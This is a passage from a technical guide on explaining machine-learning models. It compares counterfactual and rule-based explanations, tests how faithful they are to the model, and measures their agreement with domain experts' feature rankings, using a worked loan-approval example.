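Moving in small steps keeps the counterfactual close to the boundary. If the analyst restored values in R's application instead, R's score of 35 would keep almost every change from altering the decision, and only D's income of 28 would bring back a refusal. But points along a line can be impossible, such as an applicant with 0.6 of a late payment. Alfeo and colleagues acknowledge that a point halfway between two categories may be meaningless, but they leave plausibility outside the scope of their study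 because users never see these points. The ranking still depends on the model's outputs for them.

BoCSoR's advantage is speed. On a handwriting dataset with 16 features, Alfeo and colleagues ranked the features in half a second with BoCSoR and in 73 seconds with SHAP. But BoCSoR isn't guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual, and it only ranks features, so it can't show whether a higher value counts for or against a prediction.

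### Enough or needed

Copying a value in tests whether a change is sufficient on its own. Restoring a value tests whether a change is necessary, meaning that the counterfactual stops working without it. A change that is necessary for one counterfactual may not be necessary for another. For example, on the way from A to R, the model would not have approved A at the fourth step without the lower debt, but switching A's postcode flag gets the loan approved with the debt unchanged.

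Researchers also apply "necessary" and "sufficient" to the original values instead of the changes, which reverses their meaning. Mothilal and Tan call a value necessary for the model's output if changing it alone alters that output. A's postcode flag of 1 is therefore necessary for the refusal, because switching it is sufficient for approval.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes stronger from weaker counterfactual explanations. Necessary reasons for a single case are existing values that, if replaced with any others, would change the decision. A's postcode flag qualifies because its only other value, 0, gets A approved. B's income of 30 does not, since B would still be refused with 31. Sufficient reasons are new values that change the decision. Strong ones do so whatever the values of the other features, while weak ones need only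 do so in the case at hand. A postcode flag of 0 is a weak reason because, although it gets A approved, B and D already have it and were refused.

Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods for finding counterfactuals produce the weak kind. They also prove that any method that accepts only the strong kind will fail to return an explanation in some cases. A rule such as "a postcode flag of 0 leads to approval" therefore usually needs the qualifier "for this applicant", and an expert who knows of refused applicants with a flag of 0 has not found a flaw in the model.

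### Rules for one case

LORE, or Local Rule-based Explanations, creates its own cases instead of pairing existing ones. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, generate them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidates and keeps the best. It starts with 500 copies of the case and scores each candidate z against the original case x as

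fitness(z) = 1 if z gets the wanted answer (otherwise 0) + (1 − distance between x and z) − 1 if z is identical to x (otherwise 0).

The distance runs from 0 to 1, so the best candidates get the wanted answer while staying close to x. In each generation, the algorithm keeps the highest-scoring candidates, swaps values between some of them, and randomly replaces some values with others drawn from the data. It runs for ten generations with the original answer as the wanted one, then again from another 500 copies with the opposite answer. This produces about 1,000 cases, many near the part of the boundary closest to x.

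LORE then trains a small decision tree to predict the black box's answers to these cases. The path that x follows through the tree becomes a factual rule, which gives conditions for the current answer. The counterfactual rules are the paths to the opposite answer on which x fails the fewest conditions. In one of the paper's examples, the tree predicts that the black box will refuse a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The factual rule is that clerks aged 25 or under with an income of 900 or less are refused. Two counterfactual rules each need one change, either an income above 900 or a different job. Two other paths to approval need two changes, so LORE leaves them out.

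These rules describe the tree, which may differ from the black box, so the analyst should test each suggested change on the black box itself. In the loan model, each extra unit of debt raises the income an applicant needs by one unit, so the decision boundary slopes. A tree that splits on one feature at a time can only approximate this slope with a staircase, and each stair adds conditions to the rules.

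*Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), which proposes a rival method, criticizes LORE for generating cases that don't follow the distribution of the original data. It also finds LORE's rules overcomplicated and inconsistent with SHAP values. The inconsistency is less serious than the other two problems, because SHAP normally explains the model's score and LORE explains its decision, so some inconsistency is expected.

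A factual rule also claims much more than a counterfactual one. "Clerks aged 25 or under with an income of 900 or less are refused" is false if the model approves even one such clerk, whereas one altered case is enough to establish a counterfactual. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) tested rules from two earlier systems against all possible values of the remaining features. On census income data, 97.4% of the rules from one system had exceptions, as did about 87% of those from the other, Anchor. Some exceptions may be combinations of values that no real person has, but the percentages show how easily a factual rule can overstate what a model does.

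Geng and colleagues also prove a connection between the two kinds of rule. If changing a set of features can get an applicant approved, every exceptionless rule for the refusal must include at least one of those features. A could get approved by changing any one of income, debt or the postcode flag alone, so a rule that guarantees A's refusal must include all three. One such rule is that the model refuses anyone in a flagged district with an income of at most 40 and a debt of at least 15. It needs no condition on late payments, because such an applicant can score at most 15.

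The analyst can use this to test an officer's claim that some combination of values always leads to refusal. The analyst holds those values fixed and changes the others to look for an approval. A single approval disproves the claim, but failing to find one proves it only if the search covered every combination of the other values.

### Rules over regions

*Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) presents T-CREx, which also uses decision trees but looks for ranges of input values that usually get the desired answer. T-CREx runs the black box on a realistic dataset and trains a tree to predict its answers. Each branch or leaf covers a region, such as all people aged 40 to 51 who work at most 40 hours a week. T-CREx keeps the regions that contain at least a minimum share of the data (2% in the main experiments) and where the model gives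 the desired answer at least a minimum share of the time, such as 90%. If one acceptable region lies inside another, it keeps only the larger one.

These regions are the counterfactual rules. T-CREx uses their boundaries to divide all possible inputs into cells, so that everyone in a cell would need to change the same features to reach a given region. It assigns each cell the rule that needs the fewest changes, and breaks ties in favor of the region with more data. A second tree then merges neighboring cells with the same rule into larger areas called metarules, which specify who should get each rule.

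Bewley and colleagues give an example from a model that predicts whether someone has a high income. For an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree who works 35 hours a week, the rule is to be married and have at least a bachelor's degree, while staying between the ages of 40 and 51 and working no more than 40 hours a week. If the same person were 55, the rule would also require working at least 41 hours. The rules thus separate what has to change from what has to stay the same, which RaMiCo's averages do not. Experts often make this distinction, for instance when they expect a degree to matter more at some ages than at others.

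Some of these rules are useless as advice but still show which inputs the model relies on, which is what a comparison with experts needs. For a model that predicts diabetes, one rule requires a glucose level of at most 139.5 and an age of at most 30.5. Several patients already met the glucose condition but were too old, which a doctor can't change, but the rule shows that the model relies on age. Glucose appeared in the rules for all 23 test patients whom the model classified as diabetic. It had to change for 16 of them and stay within a range for the other 7, so counting only the changes would underestimate its role.

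T-CREx is also fast because it does most of its work in advance. Bewley and colleagues explained all the test cases from nine datasets in under five seconds, while LORE and two other methods took far longer. The main drawback of T-CREx is imprecision, since up to 10% of the data in a region may get the wrong answer. Raising the required accuracy from 90% to 99% produces narrower rules with more conditions. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) avoids this problem for models made of many decision trees. It finds the nearest region with a different answer for every possible input in advance, which guarantees the closest counterfactual but requires access to the trees.

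### Which cases to start from

RaMiCo can choose its pairs in three ways. Boundary pairs are very similar cases from different classes, so they show which small differences determine close decisions. Typical pairs come from the centre of each class and show what separates an ordinary refusal from an ordinary approval. Random pairs cover a wider range of cases, but the resulting rules are harder to interpret because they don't describe any particular kind of case.

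Gagliardi and colleagues found that, for any two of the three choices, at least 30% of the rules from one were absent from the other. On the census data, 73.1% of the rules from random pairs were absent from those from boundary pairs. Typical pairs produced the most realistic altered cases and random pairs generally the least, judging by how easily an algorithm could tell the altered cases from the rest of the data. Gagliardi and colleagues therefore combined all three.

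Even the combination can miss a lot. Gagliardi and colleagues tested RaMiCo on decision trees, whose actual rules anyone can read. On one of the paper-machine datasets, the extracted rules matched the features in up to 94% of the tree's leaves. On the census data, they matched 21% when the algorithm started from 10 cases per class and 39% when it started from 100. A feature that appears in no extracted rule may therefore still affect the model's decisions.

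The choice of comparison cases affects other methods too. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) trains a decision tree to separate attacks on a computer network from counterfactual versions that the detector classifies as harmless. Replacing the counterfactuals with randomly chosen harmless traffic could produce rules that involve different features, because ordinary harmless traffic differs from an attack in many ways unrelated to the detector's decision, while a counterfactual differs as little as possible.

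Cases compared with experts' answers should fit the question the experts were asked. The loan officer ranked features for applicants in general, so typical and random pairs fit better. Boundary pairs would suit an officer who was asked what should decide close cases. If the analyst has only boundary results, a feature that separates hopeless applications from safe ones could seem unimportant because close cases rarely differ on it.

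### When features act together

Changing one feature at a time misses changes that work only in combination. When the analyst copies R's values into A's application one by one, only the postcode flag gets A approved. But R's income, debt and late payments would each raise A's score by 5, from 10 to 15, so any two of them would raise it to 20, which is enough for approval. A single-feature method would miss these three pairs, two of which include debt, and would make A's refusal seem to depend only on postcode.

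The same thing happens in the three-feature system of Fernández-Loría and colleagues, where only removing A1 and A2 together changes the answer. An expert would be right to call both features relevant, even though each has a flip rate of 0 in that case.

Mothilal and Tan found similar effects in real data. On the German credit dataset, changing all three of the features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest was not enough to find counterfactuals for every applicant. When they instead held one top feature fixed and changed the others, they still found counterfactuals almost every time. So whether the model's answer changed or stayed the same rarely depended on any one feature.

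Another way to rank features is to let a search change as many as it needs, then count how often it changes each one. This picks up combinations of features, but the ranking depends on the search. Mothilal and Tan used DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals that differ from one another. For 98% of the German applicants they tested, the two features DiCE changed most often were those LIME ranked 13th and 18th out of 20. A search that favors variety will change features that a search for the single closest counterfactual would leave unchanged.

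Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. Five features have 10 pairs, but 20 features have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A reasonable compromise is to test every single feature and pair, plus any larger combination that an expert mentioned. The analyst should also run a search that changes several features at once, since the experts may not have thought of the combinations that most affect the model's output. LORE and T-CREx can both find such combinations. Gagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that RaMiCo's simpler rules may miss them, and that methods with longer rules sometimes matched the model better.

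### Text and images

All of these methods rely on each feature meaning something to a person. That assumption fails for images, because changing one pixel rarely affects the model's answer and no expert has a view about a single pixel. Gagliardi and colleagues suggest changing groups of related features together, or working with a model's internal representation of the image if its dimensions correspond to recognizable concepts. The second option requires access to the model's inner workings.

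For images, the analyst can divide the picture into regions and test the effect of keeping or removing them. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes earlier work that looks for the smallest region that preserves the model's answer when everything else is removed, and the smallest region whose removal changes it. These regions can differ. If an X-ray shows the same sign of disease in both lungs, either lung may be enough for a diagnosis, but the analyst has to remove both signs to change it. A radiologist who marked only one sign would match the first result but not the second.

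An analyst who removes a region of an image has to replace it with something, and a black rectangle may itself affect the model. It is safer to try several replacements, such as a blurred version of the region and a patch from a similar image, and to trust a result only if it holds for all of them.

With text, the analyst can delete or replace words, but single words are often too small a unit. Removing "not" from a sentence reverses its meaning, while removing one of two synonyms may do nothing. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) instead uses concepts to build rules for language models that judge other text. Each rule links an answer to the presence of one concept, despite certain others. For a model that screens text for harmful content, a rule might be that a request for weapon-making instructions is harmful despite being framed as fiction.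 An expert can agree or disagree with such a rule much more easily than with a list of words.

Someone has to decide which texts contain a concept, and if a second model does this labelling, its mistakes can look like mistakes in the model the analyst wants to explain. The analyst should therefore have people check a sample of the labels, and then rewrite some texts to add or remove a concept while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Running the original model on these texts is the closest equivalent to switching A's postcode flag.

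## Checking that the rules describe the model

Before comparing the extracted rules with the officer's answers, the analyst needs to check the rules against the model, because a false rule can match an expert's expectations perfectly. Suppose the analyst trains a decision tree on the model's decisions on the five loan applicants. The tree needs only one split to separate R from the rest, which gives the rule "approve if income is above 42.5". This rule fits all five applicants, and the officer, who expects higher incomes to help, would agree with it. But when the analyst raises A's income to 45, the model still refuses A, so the rule is false.

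False findings can also produce conflicts. For example, debt's misleading flip rate of 0 seems to contradict the officer's belief that debt matters most. In both cases the officer would be judging something the model doesn't do, and the officer's reaction wouldn't reveal the mistake. Only running the model again can reveal it, so this check has to come before any comparison.

### Two meanings of fidelity

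For counterfactual rules, Gagliardi and colleagues calculate fidelity as

fidelity = 100 × (number of cases where M(x) = c and M(x′) = p) / (number of cases),

where M is the model, x is a case, x′ is the same case after the changes in its rule, c is the answer before the changes and p is the answer that should follow them. For example, the rule about raising income to 45 works for three of the four refused applicants, so its fidelity is 75%.

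Researchers also use "fidelity" to mean how often a simple substitute for the model, such as a decision tree, gives the same answers as the model on unaltered cases. This is easier to achieve. *ReasonX* (2026), which uses such trees to answer questions about a model, reports a fidelity of 0.921 for one of them. The income split above would score a perfect 1 on the five applicants, so a high score does not guarantee that the model will respond to a change as the rule predicts.

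White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, measure how closely a regression equation fitted around a single case matches the model. They change one feature in small, regular steps until the model's answer flips, then compare the size of that change with the change the equation predicts. The difference is the error. For one patient whom a model classified as diabetic, the equation predicted that the classification would flip if glucose fell by 0.512 on a rescaled measure. It actually flipped at a fall of 0.557, so the error was 0.045.

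White and d'Avila Garcez call an easily understood explanation with poor fidelity "just misinformation". In one experiment on census data, the equations fitted the model's outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97, and gave the same classification 98% of the time. But only 59% of the changes they predicted were within 0.25 of the change the model required. For LIME's equations, the figure was between 12% and 30% on five datasets, although LIME was not designed to predict counterfactuals.

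### Breaking a rule's conditions

Factual rules, which give conditions for the current answer, need a different test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes one in which the analyst alters a case so that it no longer meets the rule's conditions, then checks whether the model's answer changes. The analyst can count the changed answers or, if the model reports probabilities, measure how much those probabilities change.

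In *EvaluateXAI*, Awal and Roy (2024) apply this test to LIME and to PyExplainer, a method that produces rules about software. Most of the models they explain predict whether a change to a program will introduce a bug. They move each feature in a rule one standard deviation past the rule's threshold and calculate how often the classification flips. They also check the direction of the effect. For one program change with a predicted risk of 77%, PyExplainer's rule implied that fewer lines of code meant more risk. But cutting the lines from 11 to 1 lowered the predicted risk to 68%, and raising them to 21 left it at 77%.

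However, changing an input so that a true rule no longer applies does not always change the model's answer. The loan model refuses everyone with an income below 20, as long as nobody has a negative debt. But an applicant with an income of 15, a debt of 10 and one late payment would still be refused with an income of 25, because the debt and the late payment would keep the score at 10. Only a search for exceptions can therefore show whether a factual rule is true.

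A change in the model's answer can also mislead if the analyst breaks several of a rule's conditions at once. Suppose a rule attributes A's refusal to an income below 42, a debt above 12 and more than five years in the job. Changing these to 45, 10 and 2 gets A approved, although the change in years contributed nothing. The analyst can find the irrelevant condition by restoring the original values one at a time and checking whether A is still approved.

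### What a fidelity of 74% or 45% means for an expert

Gagliardi and colleagues measured RaMiCo's fidelity on five datasets, using a neural network and an ensemble of decision trees for each. RaMiCo averaged 73.7%, compared with 61.3% for LORE and 70.15% for rules taken from a single decision tree trained to imitate the model. Fidelity varied widely. RaMiCo reached 94% for the neural network on one of the paper-machine datasets, but 45% and 50% for the two models on the Telco data, which concern customers leaving a phone company. The other two methods scored lower on Telco, at 37% to 44%. On data about cars, the imitating tree's rules reached 92%, compared with 81% for RaMiCo.

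With a success rate of 73.7%, the changes in the rules fail to produce the predicted answer in about one case in four. On the Telco data they fail for at least half of the customers. An expert who objects to a Telco rule may well be objecting to something the model doesn't do, and approval of a rule tells the expert little about the model. Still, a success rate of 45% is better than it sounds, because most arbitrary changes leave a model's answer as it was. Random changes to the same number of features would therefore be a fairer baseline than a coin toss.

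The figures may also overstate how well the rules describe the model. Gagliardi and colleagues measured fidelity on the data they had used to train the models, and it could be lower for new customers. They also applied all the rules selected for a case together. Selecting more rules raises fidelity, but some of that gain is automatic, because copying all of R's values into A's application makes the two identical, and the model is then certain to approve A. A single rule can therefore be useless even if the set it belongs to has high fidelity.

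Before an expert sees a rule, the analyst should test it separately from other rules, on cases not used to produce it, and write the result beside it, for example "worked for 34 of 40 refused applicants". One confirmed case can establish a counterfactual, but a claim about refused applicants in general needs a high success rate over many of them.

### Unrealistic and fragile counterfactuals

A rule can describe the model correctly and still be useless for the comparison, because the officer has no expectations about an altered application that describes somebody who could not exist. Gagliardi and colleagues look for such cases with an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate each case from the rest. Unusual cases need fewer splits. RaMiCo scores every altered case and averages the scores for each rule. A score of 0 matches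 the most ordinary case in the original data and 1 matches the most unusual, so a score above 1 means a case is more unusual than any in that data. The average scores were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

An average can hide a few impossible cases, so the analyst should also look at the worst scores. *CONFEX* (2025) uses another test, the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data are around a case and around its neighbors. Both tests detect rarity rather than impossibility. If the bank also recorded age, a 22-year-old with 15 years in the same job might pass, because each value is common by itself. The experts can rule out such combinations directly. A rare but possible applicant should stay in the results with a label, since a bank may particularly want to know how its model treats unusual people.

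Even a realistic counterfactual may hold only at a single point. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves a general version of this. If the model could be any continuous function, we learn no more about its behavior on other inputs from one counterfactual than from the original prediction, unless similar inputs are also known to get the new answer. The loan model is far simpler, but A's case shows the problem. Switching the postcode flag only just gets A approved, and one more unit of debt would bring back the refusal. The analyst can say that postcode decides A's application, but can't yet say the same for people like A. *CONFEX* measures this fragility by making many small changes to the counterfactual and recording how much the predictions vary.

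### Correlated features

Suppose a lender records both annual income and monthly pay, and the model uses only monthly pay. Changing annual income alone will never alter a decision, so a loan officer who expects income to matter will seem wrong. Gagliardi and colleagues describe the same problem for extracted rules. If the model relies on a feature correlated with the one named in the rule, changing the named feature may not affect the output, and the rule's fidelity for that case is then 0.

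The low score is accurate because the rule misdescribes the model, but it does not show that income is irrelevant. The analyst should first change correlated features together, which also makes the altered applications more realistic, and then change each one separately to find out which the model uses. The officer's expectation is about income in general, so the analyst should compare it with the result of the joint change.

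### Several good answers and several runs

Changing any one of income, debt or the postcode flag can get A approved, but only the postcode change conflicts with the officer's view that postcode must not matter. A bank that wanted to avoid criticism could report only the income change without saying anything false.

Existing counterfactual methods offer many explanations to choose from. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one applicant from an Australian credit dataset and got widely varying explanations. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), methods differ most when they are designed for different goals, such as changing as few features as possible or staying close to real data.

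*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds no clear guidelines for judging counterfactuals beyond checking that they are valid. It suggests first discarding any counterfactual that another one matches or beats on every criterion. From the rest, the analyst picks the one closest to an imaginary ideal with the best value on each criterion. This makes the choice reproducible, but it can drop the one counterfactual an expert would object to. For a must-not-matter feature, the analyst should therefore search specifically for violations and report every one.

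The same method can also give different results on different runs, because many methods generate their test cases at random. Awal and Roy ran PyExplainer ten times on one program change and got four different explanations. One gave fewer than 11 lines of code as the reason, and another gave more than 11. LIME gave two different explanations in ten runs. Across all their combinations of models, datasets and measures, PyExplainer was inconsistent in 86% and LIME in 78%.

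If an analyst runs such a method only once, its agreement with an expert could depend on luck. It is better to choose the random seeds (the numbers that start the random process) in advance, run the method with each, and report how often each finding recurs. A recurring finding could still be false, but the analyst can test it on the model. In the example above, the two direct tests counted against the rule that too few lines were to blame.

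### Equally accurate models

If the bank retrains its model, the new one may be just as accurate but work differently. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest error found. Two models in the set may make the same prediction for different reasons, or make different predictions. In an example from *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), one model refuses an applicant whom an equally accurate model would approve, so the applicant has a reason to question the decision.

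The number of such models does not reliably indicate how much they disagree. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared several sources of randomness in training. Varying a network's random starting weights produced smaller Rashomon sets but more disagreement over predictions. It also tended to make explanations vary the most.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that feature rankings face a limit here. They consider three properties:

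- A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair of features.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, and equally good models rely on them in opposite orders. Suppose one model relies more on income than on monthly pay and another does the reverse. A complete ranking has to rank one above the other, say income above monthly pay. A stable ranking must then use that order for both models, which is unfaithful to the second. The opposite order would be unfaithful to the first.

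All of this depends on the models ranking the features in different orders, which correlation alone doesn't guarantee. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on breast cancer data with 30 features, each with a different random seed. Two measurements of the largest cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order reversed at a rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order reversed at a rate of only 2%, because one is clearly more important than the other.

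Of the 435 pairs of features, 162 (37%) had a reversal rate above 10%. Some of these reversals came from using different test cases for each model. With a fixed test set, the number fell to 102 pairs (23%).

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP scores of many models and accepting ties, which gives up completeness. This may take more than the 25 models they generally advise. The order of worst perimeter and worst area still reversed 30% of the time when scores were averaged over 25 models. The rate fell to zero with 50, but there were only 50 models to draw from, so those averages could hardly differ.

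For a comparison with experts, the right response depends on whether the claim is about one deployed model or the training method. The theorem doesn't prevent an analyst from ranking features faithfully for the deployed model, which is the one that decides people's applications. An average over 50 models describes the training method and may not describe any single model exactly. But if a bank retrains every few months, an expert's disagreement with the model about the order of two correlated features may disappear in the next version.

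To test the order of a pair, Caraker and colleagues train at least five models and compute

Z = |mean difference in importance| / (s / √M),

where s is the standard deviation of the difference and M is the number of models. If Z is below 1.96, the analyst should report the two features as tied and compare their combined importance with what the experts expect.

### Showing rules and attributions together

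An analyst can also look for mistakes by comparing different kinds of explanation. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that does this for random forests, models made of many decision trees. The interface extracts rules by following every path through the trees and computes attributions with LIME and two versions of SHAP. A grid shows each feature's range of values, coloured red where the values push the prediction towards a chosen class and blue where they push it away. The size of a square on top shows how many rules for that class involve those values.

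The first case study by Kathirgamanathan and colleagues used the German credit data and a forest of 200 trees, which classified 76% of 300 test applicants correctly. Both the rules and the attributions linked long loans, large loans and savings below 100 marks to bad credit. For installment plans with other lenders, all three attribution methods gave the same direction, and the rules gave the opposite one. The researchers advise caution about that feature. An analyst could also change its value for a sample of applicants and check how the forest's predictions change.

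The second case study covered 2,148 weather events. The forest predicted whether ice in clouds appeared in a weather model, in observations or in both. The three attribution methods largely agreed with each other, but the rules were harder to relate to their results. For example, an event's minimum height appeared in many rules but had little effect on the predictions in any direction. A split deep inside a tree counts as a rule even if few cases reach it, so a large square doesn't always mean a large effect.

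Two visualization experts and one expert in meteorological data tried the interface on the weather data. All three agreed that they could identify the features behind a prediction and that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The meteorological expert, who knew less about explanation methods, found it harder to connect the rules with the attributions. This difficulty matters because the analyst wants to compare the model with the domain expert's expectations.

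The evaluation of XALIGN had three participants and didn't compare it with another tool, so it can't show that XALIGN improves anyone's judgment. Users also judge agreement by eye, since the interface doesn't calculate it. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues warn that agreement between methods does not make a model correct, fair or causally valid. The methods also aren't fully independent, because both versions of SHAP estimate Shapley values and can share the same weaknesses.

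### Checking debt and years in job

In the loan example, both debt and years in job had a flip rate of 0 after the swaps with R. A zero can mean that the model ignores a feature or that the test didn't change it enough. R's debt was close to everyone else's, so the swaps barely changed it. The analyst can find out which explanation is right for debt by lowering each applicant's debt one unit at a time, using the step-by-step search that White and d'Avila Garcez use.

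| Applicant | Current debt | Highest debt at which the model approves |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 8 |
| D | 9 | 3 |

A large enough cut reverses all four refusals, so the apparent conflict over the officer's top-ranked feature disappears.

The analyst then tries every value from 0 to 40 for years in job, for all five applicants, and no answer changes. These tests could miss a small effect in applicants who are far from the threshold. But the debt search has shown where A's threshold lies, so the analyst repeats the test with A's debt at 5 and at 6. The model approves A at 5, where the slightest penalty for years in job would bring back the refusal, and refuses A at 6, where a benefit worth one unit of debt would bring approval. The answers still don't change, so the model appears to ignore a feature that the officer expects to help.

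### Pass or stop

A finding should go to the experts only if it passes every check that applies to it.

| Check | Pass | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | The model gives the predicted answer to the altered case | It gives another answer; discard the rule |
| A rule about many cases | It works on new cases as often as the analyst required beforehand | It fails more often; narrow it or extract it again |
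| Realism | The altered cases could occur in the data the model is meant for | Experts find impossible combinations; remove those cases and recalculate |
| No effect found | The analyst varied the feature over its whole realistic range, near the threshold and with correlated features | The test barely changed the feature, or changed it only alone; search further |
| Repeated runs | The finding recurs across seeds chosen in advance | Runs contradict one another; test the rival rules on the model |
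| Order of correlated features | The order holds after retraining, or the claim concerns one deployed model only | Retraining reverses it; report a tie |

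## Measuring agreement

Once the findings have passed these checks, the analyst can compare them with the officer's record. Several measures quantify the agreement, and they can give very different impressions of the same model. Every measure leaves something out, but the right choice depends mainly on the format of the officer's answers.

The examples below use the flip rates over all four refused applicants. Debt and years in job tie for last place, so each gets the average of ranks 4 and 5.

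| Feature | Officer's rank | Flip rate | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Income | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Late payments | 3 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Years in job | 4 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Postcode flag | 5 | 0.50 | 2 |

Debt's rate of 0 is misleading, as the step-by-step search showed. The analyst would normally correct it, but we keep it here to see how much one misleading rate affects each measure.

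### Overlap of the top features

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) proposed six measures of how much two explanations of the same prediction agree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as disagreement. Twenty-one relied most on which features ranked highest, and 24 said that scores from different methods aren't directly comparable. The measures therefore use only the order and signs of the features. This also makes them usable with experts, who can rank features but don't think in Shapley values.

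The simplest measure is feature agreement, or top-k overlap:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

The officer's top three features are debt, income and late payments, and the model's are income, the postcode flag and late payments. The lists share two features, so the overlap is 2/3. But two random lists of k features out of n overlap by k/n on average, which is 0.60 here, and any two lists of three out of five must share at least one feature.

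Kuncheva's index, from *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrects for agreement expected by chance. *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) gives the formula as (rn − k²) / (k(n − k)), where n is the total number of features, k is the number in each list, and r is the number the lists share. A value of 0 means the lists agree as much as chance would predict, and 1 means they are identical. The loan model scores (10 − 9)/6, or 0.17, which describes the result better than the uncorrected overlap of 2/3.

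Overlap suits experts who name their top few features, as the Belém specialists did. It doesn't account for the order of those features or show which ones are missing. If years in job had replaced the postcode flag in the model's top three, the overlap would still be 2/3, even though, of the two, only the postcode flag is on the must-not-matter list.

The result also depends on k, the number of top features compared. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations of models that predict when a hospital patient will deteriorate. All the methods agreed on the leading feature in 84% of cases, on the top two in 20% and on the top three in less than 3%. The analyst should therefore fix k before seeing the model's ranking, preferably at the number of features the experts had to name. Some papers instead use Jaccard similarity,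 which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. For the loan model that gives 2/4, or 0.50, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

Even counting shared features can take judgment. In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023) compare the top five features of models that predict children's readmission to hospital with predictors suggested by senior health administrators. They count at least three of SHAP's five as expert-suggested, but only the number of previous inpatient stays matches by name. The other matches seem to depend on treating related features as the same, such as length of stay and the administrators' "stay longer than a day". The analyst should decide beforehand which features count as equivalent.

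### Position and direction

Rank agreement is stricter, because a shared feature counts only if it has the same position in both lists. In the loan model, only the late payments feature qualifies, so the score is 1/3. The score expected by chance is 1/n, or 0.20. This measure suits the few experts who care about exact positions. If a model put the postcode flag first and then followed the officer's order exactly, the other four features would each be only one place off, but rank agreement would be 0. In the deterioration study, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues dropped the measure on a clinician's advice. Vital signs depend on one another, so their exact order is of little use to a doctor.

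Sign agreement counts the shared features that also push the prediction in the same direction, again divided by k. It suits expectations such as "late payments lower the chance of repayment". Income and late payments both work in the direction the officer expects, so the score is 2/3. However, a feature missing from one list lowers the score as much as a feature with the opposite sign. It is more informative to add that both of the shared features had the expected sign. (Signed rank agreement requires the same feature, position and sign, and is 1/3 here.)

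The signs can be compared only if they mean the same thing. The officer's answers are about repayment, but an attribution method may explain the refusal, and then a large debt gets a positive score. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026), which compares explanations of heart recordings with experts' marks, handles a similar problem by reversing the scores for healthy patients.

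An expert may also have a view about how two features compare, such as that debt matters more than income. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that the expert and the model put in the same order. Of the ten pairs in the loan example, the officer and the model agree on four and disagree on five, and the model ranks debt and years in job equally. The formula used by Krishna and colleagues would count this tie as agreement or disagreement depending on which feature the analyst listed first. Leaving the tie out gives 4/9, slightly below the one half expected by chance.

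Pairs of strongly correlated features are also better left out. When Caraker and colleagues retrained breast cancer models, the order of "worst radius" and "worst perimeter", which have a correlation of 0.99, reversed 36% of the time.

### Correlating whole rankings

When experts have ranked every feature, Spearman's correlation compares the complete lists. The shortcut formula given earlier for the expert ceiling is exact only when there are no ties. This example has ties, so the analyst computes the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks, which is −0.15 rather than the shortcut's −0.125. Random orders often produce values this close to 0, so the model's ranking looks unrelated to the officer's.

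Spearman's correlation does not show where two rankings differ. With five features, swapping the top two lowers it from 1 to 0.90, and so does swapping the bottom two, though most experts would care more about the top. Long lists make this worse, because the order of features that hardly matter is mostly noise.

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares SHAP rankings of 47 features after retraining several kinds of model with different random seeds. A linear model was the most stable by Spearman's correlation, at 0.917, while two ensembles of decision trees averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. But the ensembles had the most stable top five features, with Jaccard similarities of 0.80 and 0.76. Many of the 47 features had almost no importance in the ensembles, and their order changed from one seed to the next. An expert's ranking of 47 features would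 probably also be noisy near the bottom, so a low correlation could come almost entirely from features that are unimportant in both rankings.

### Giving the top more weight

Sałabun and Urbaniak (2020), in *A new coefficient of rankings similarity in decision-making problems*, designed the WS coefficient to give differences at the top more weight:

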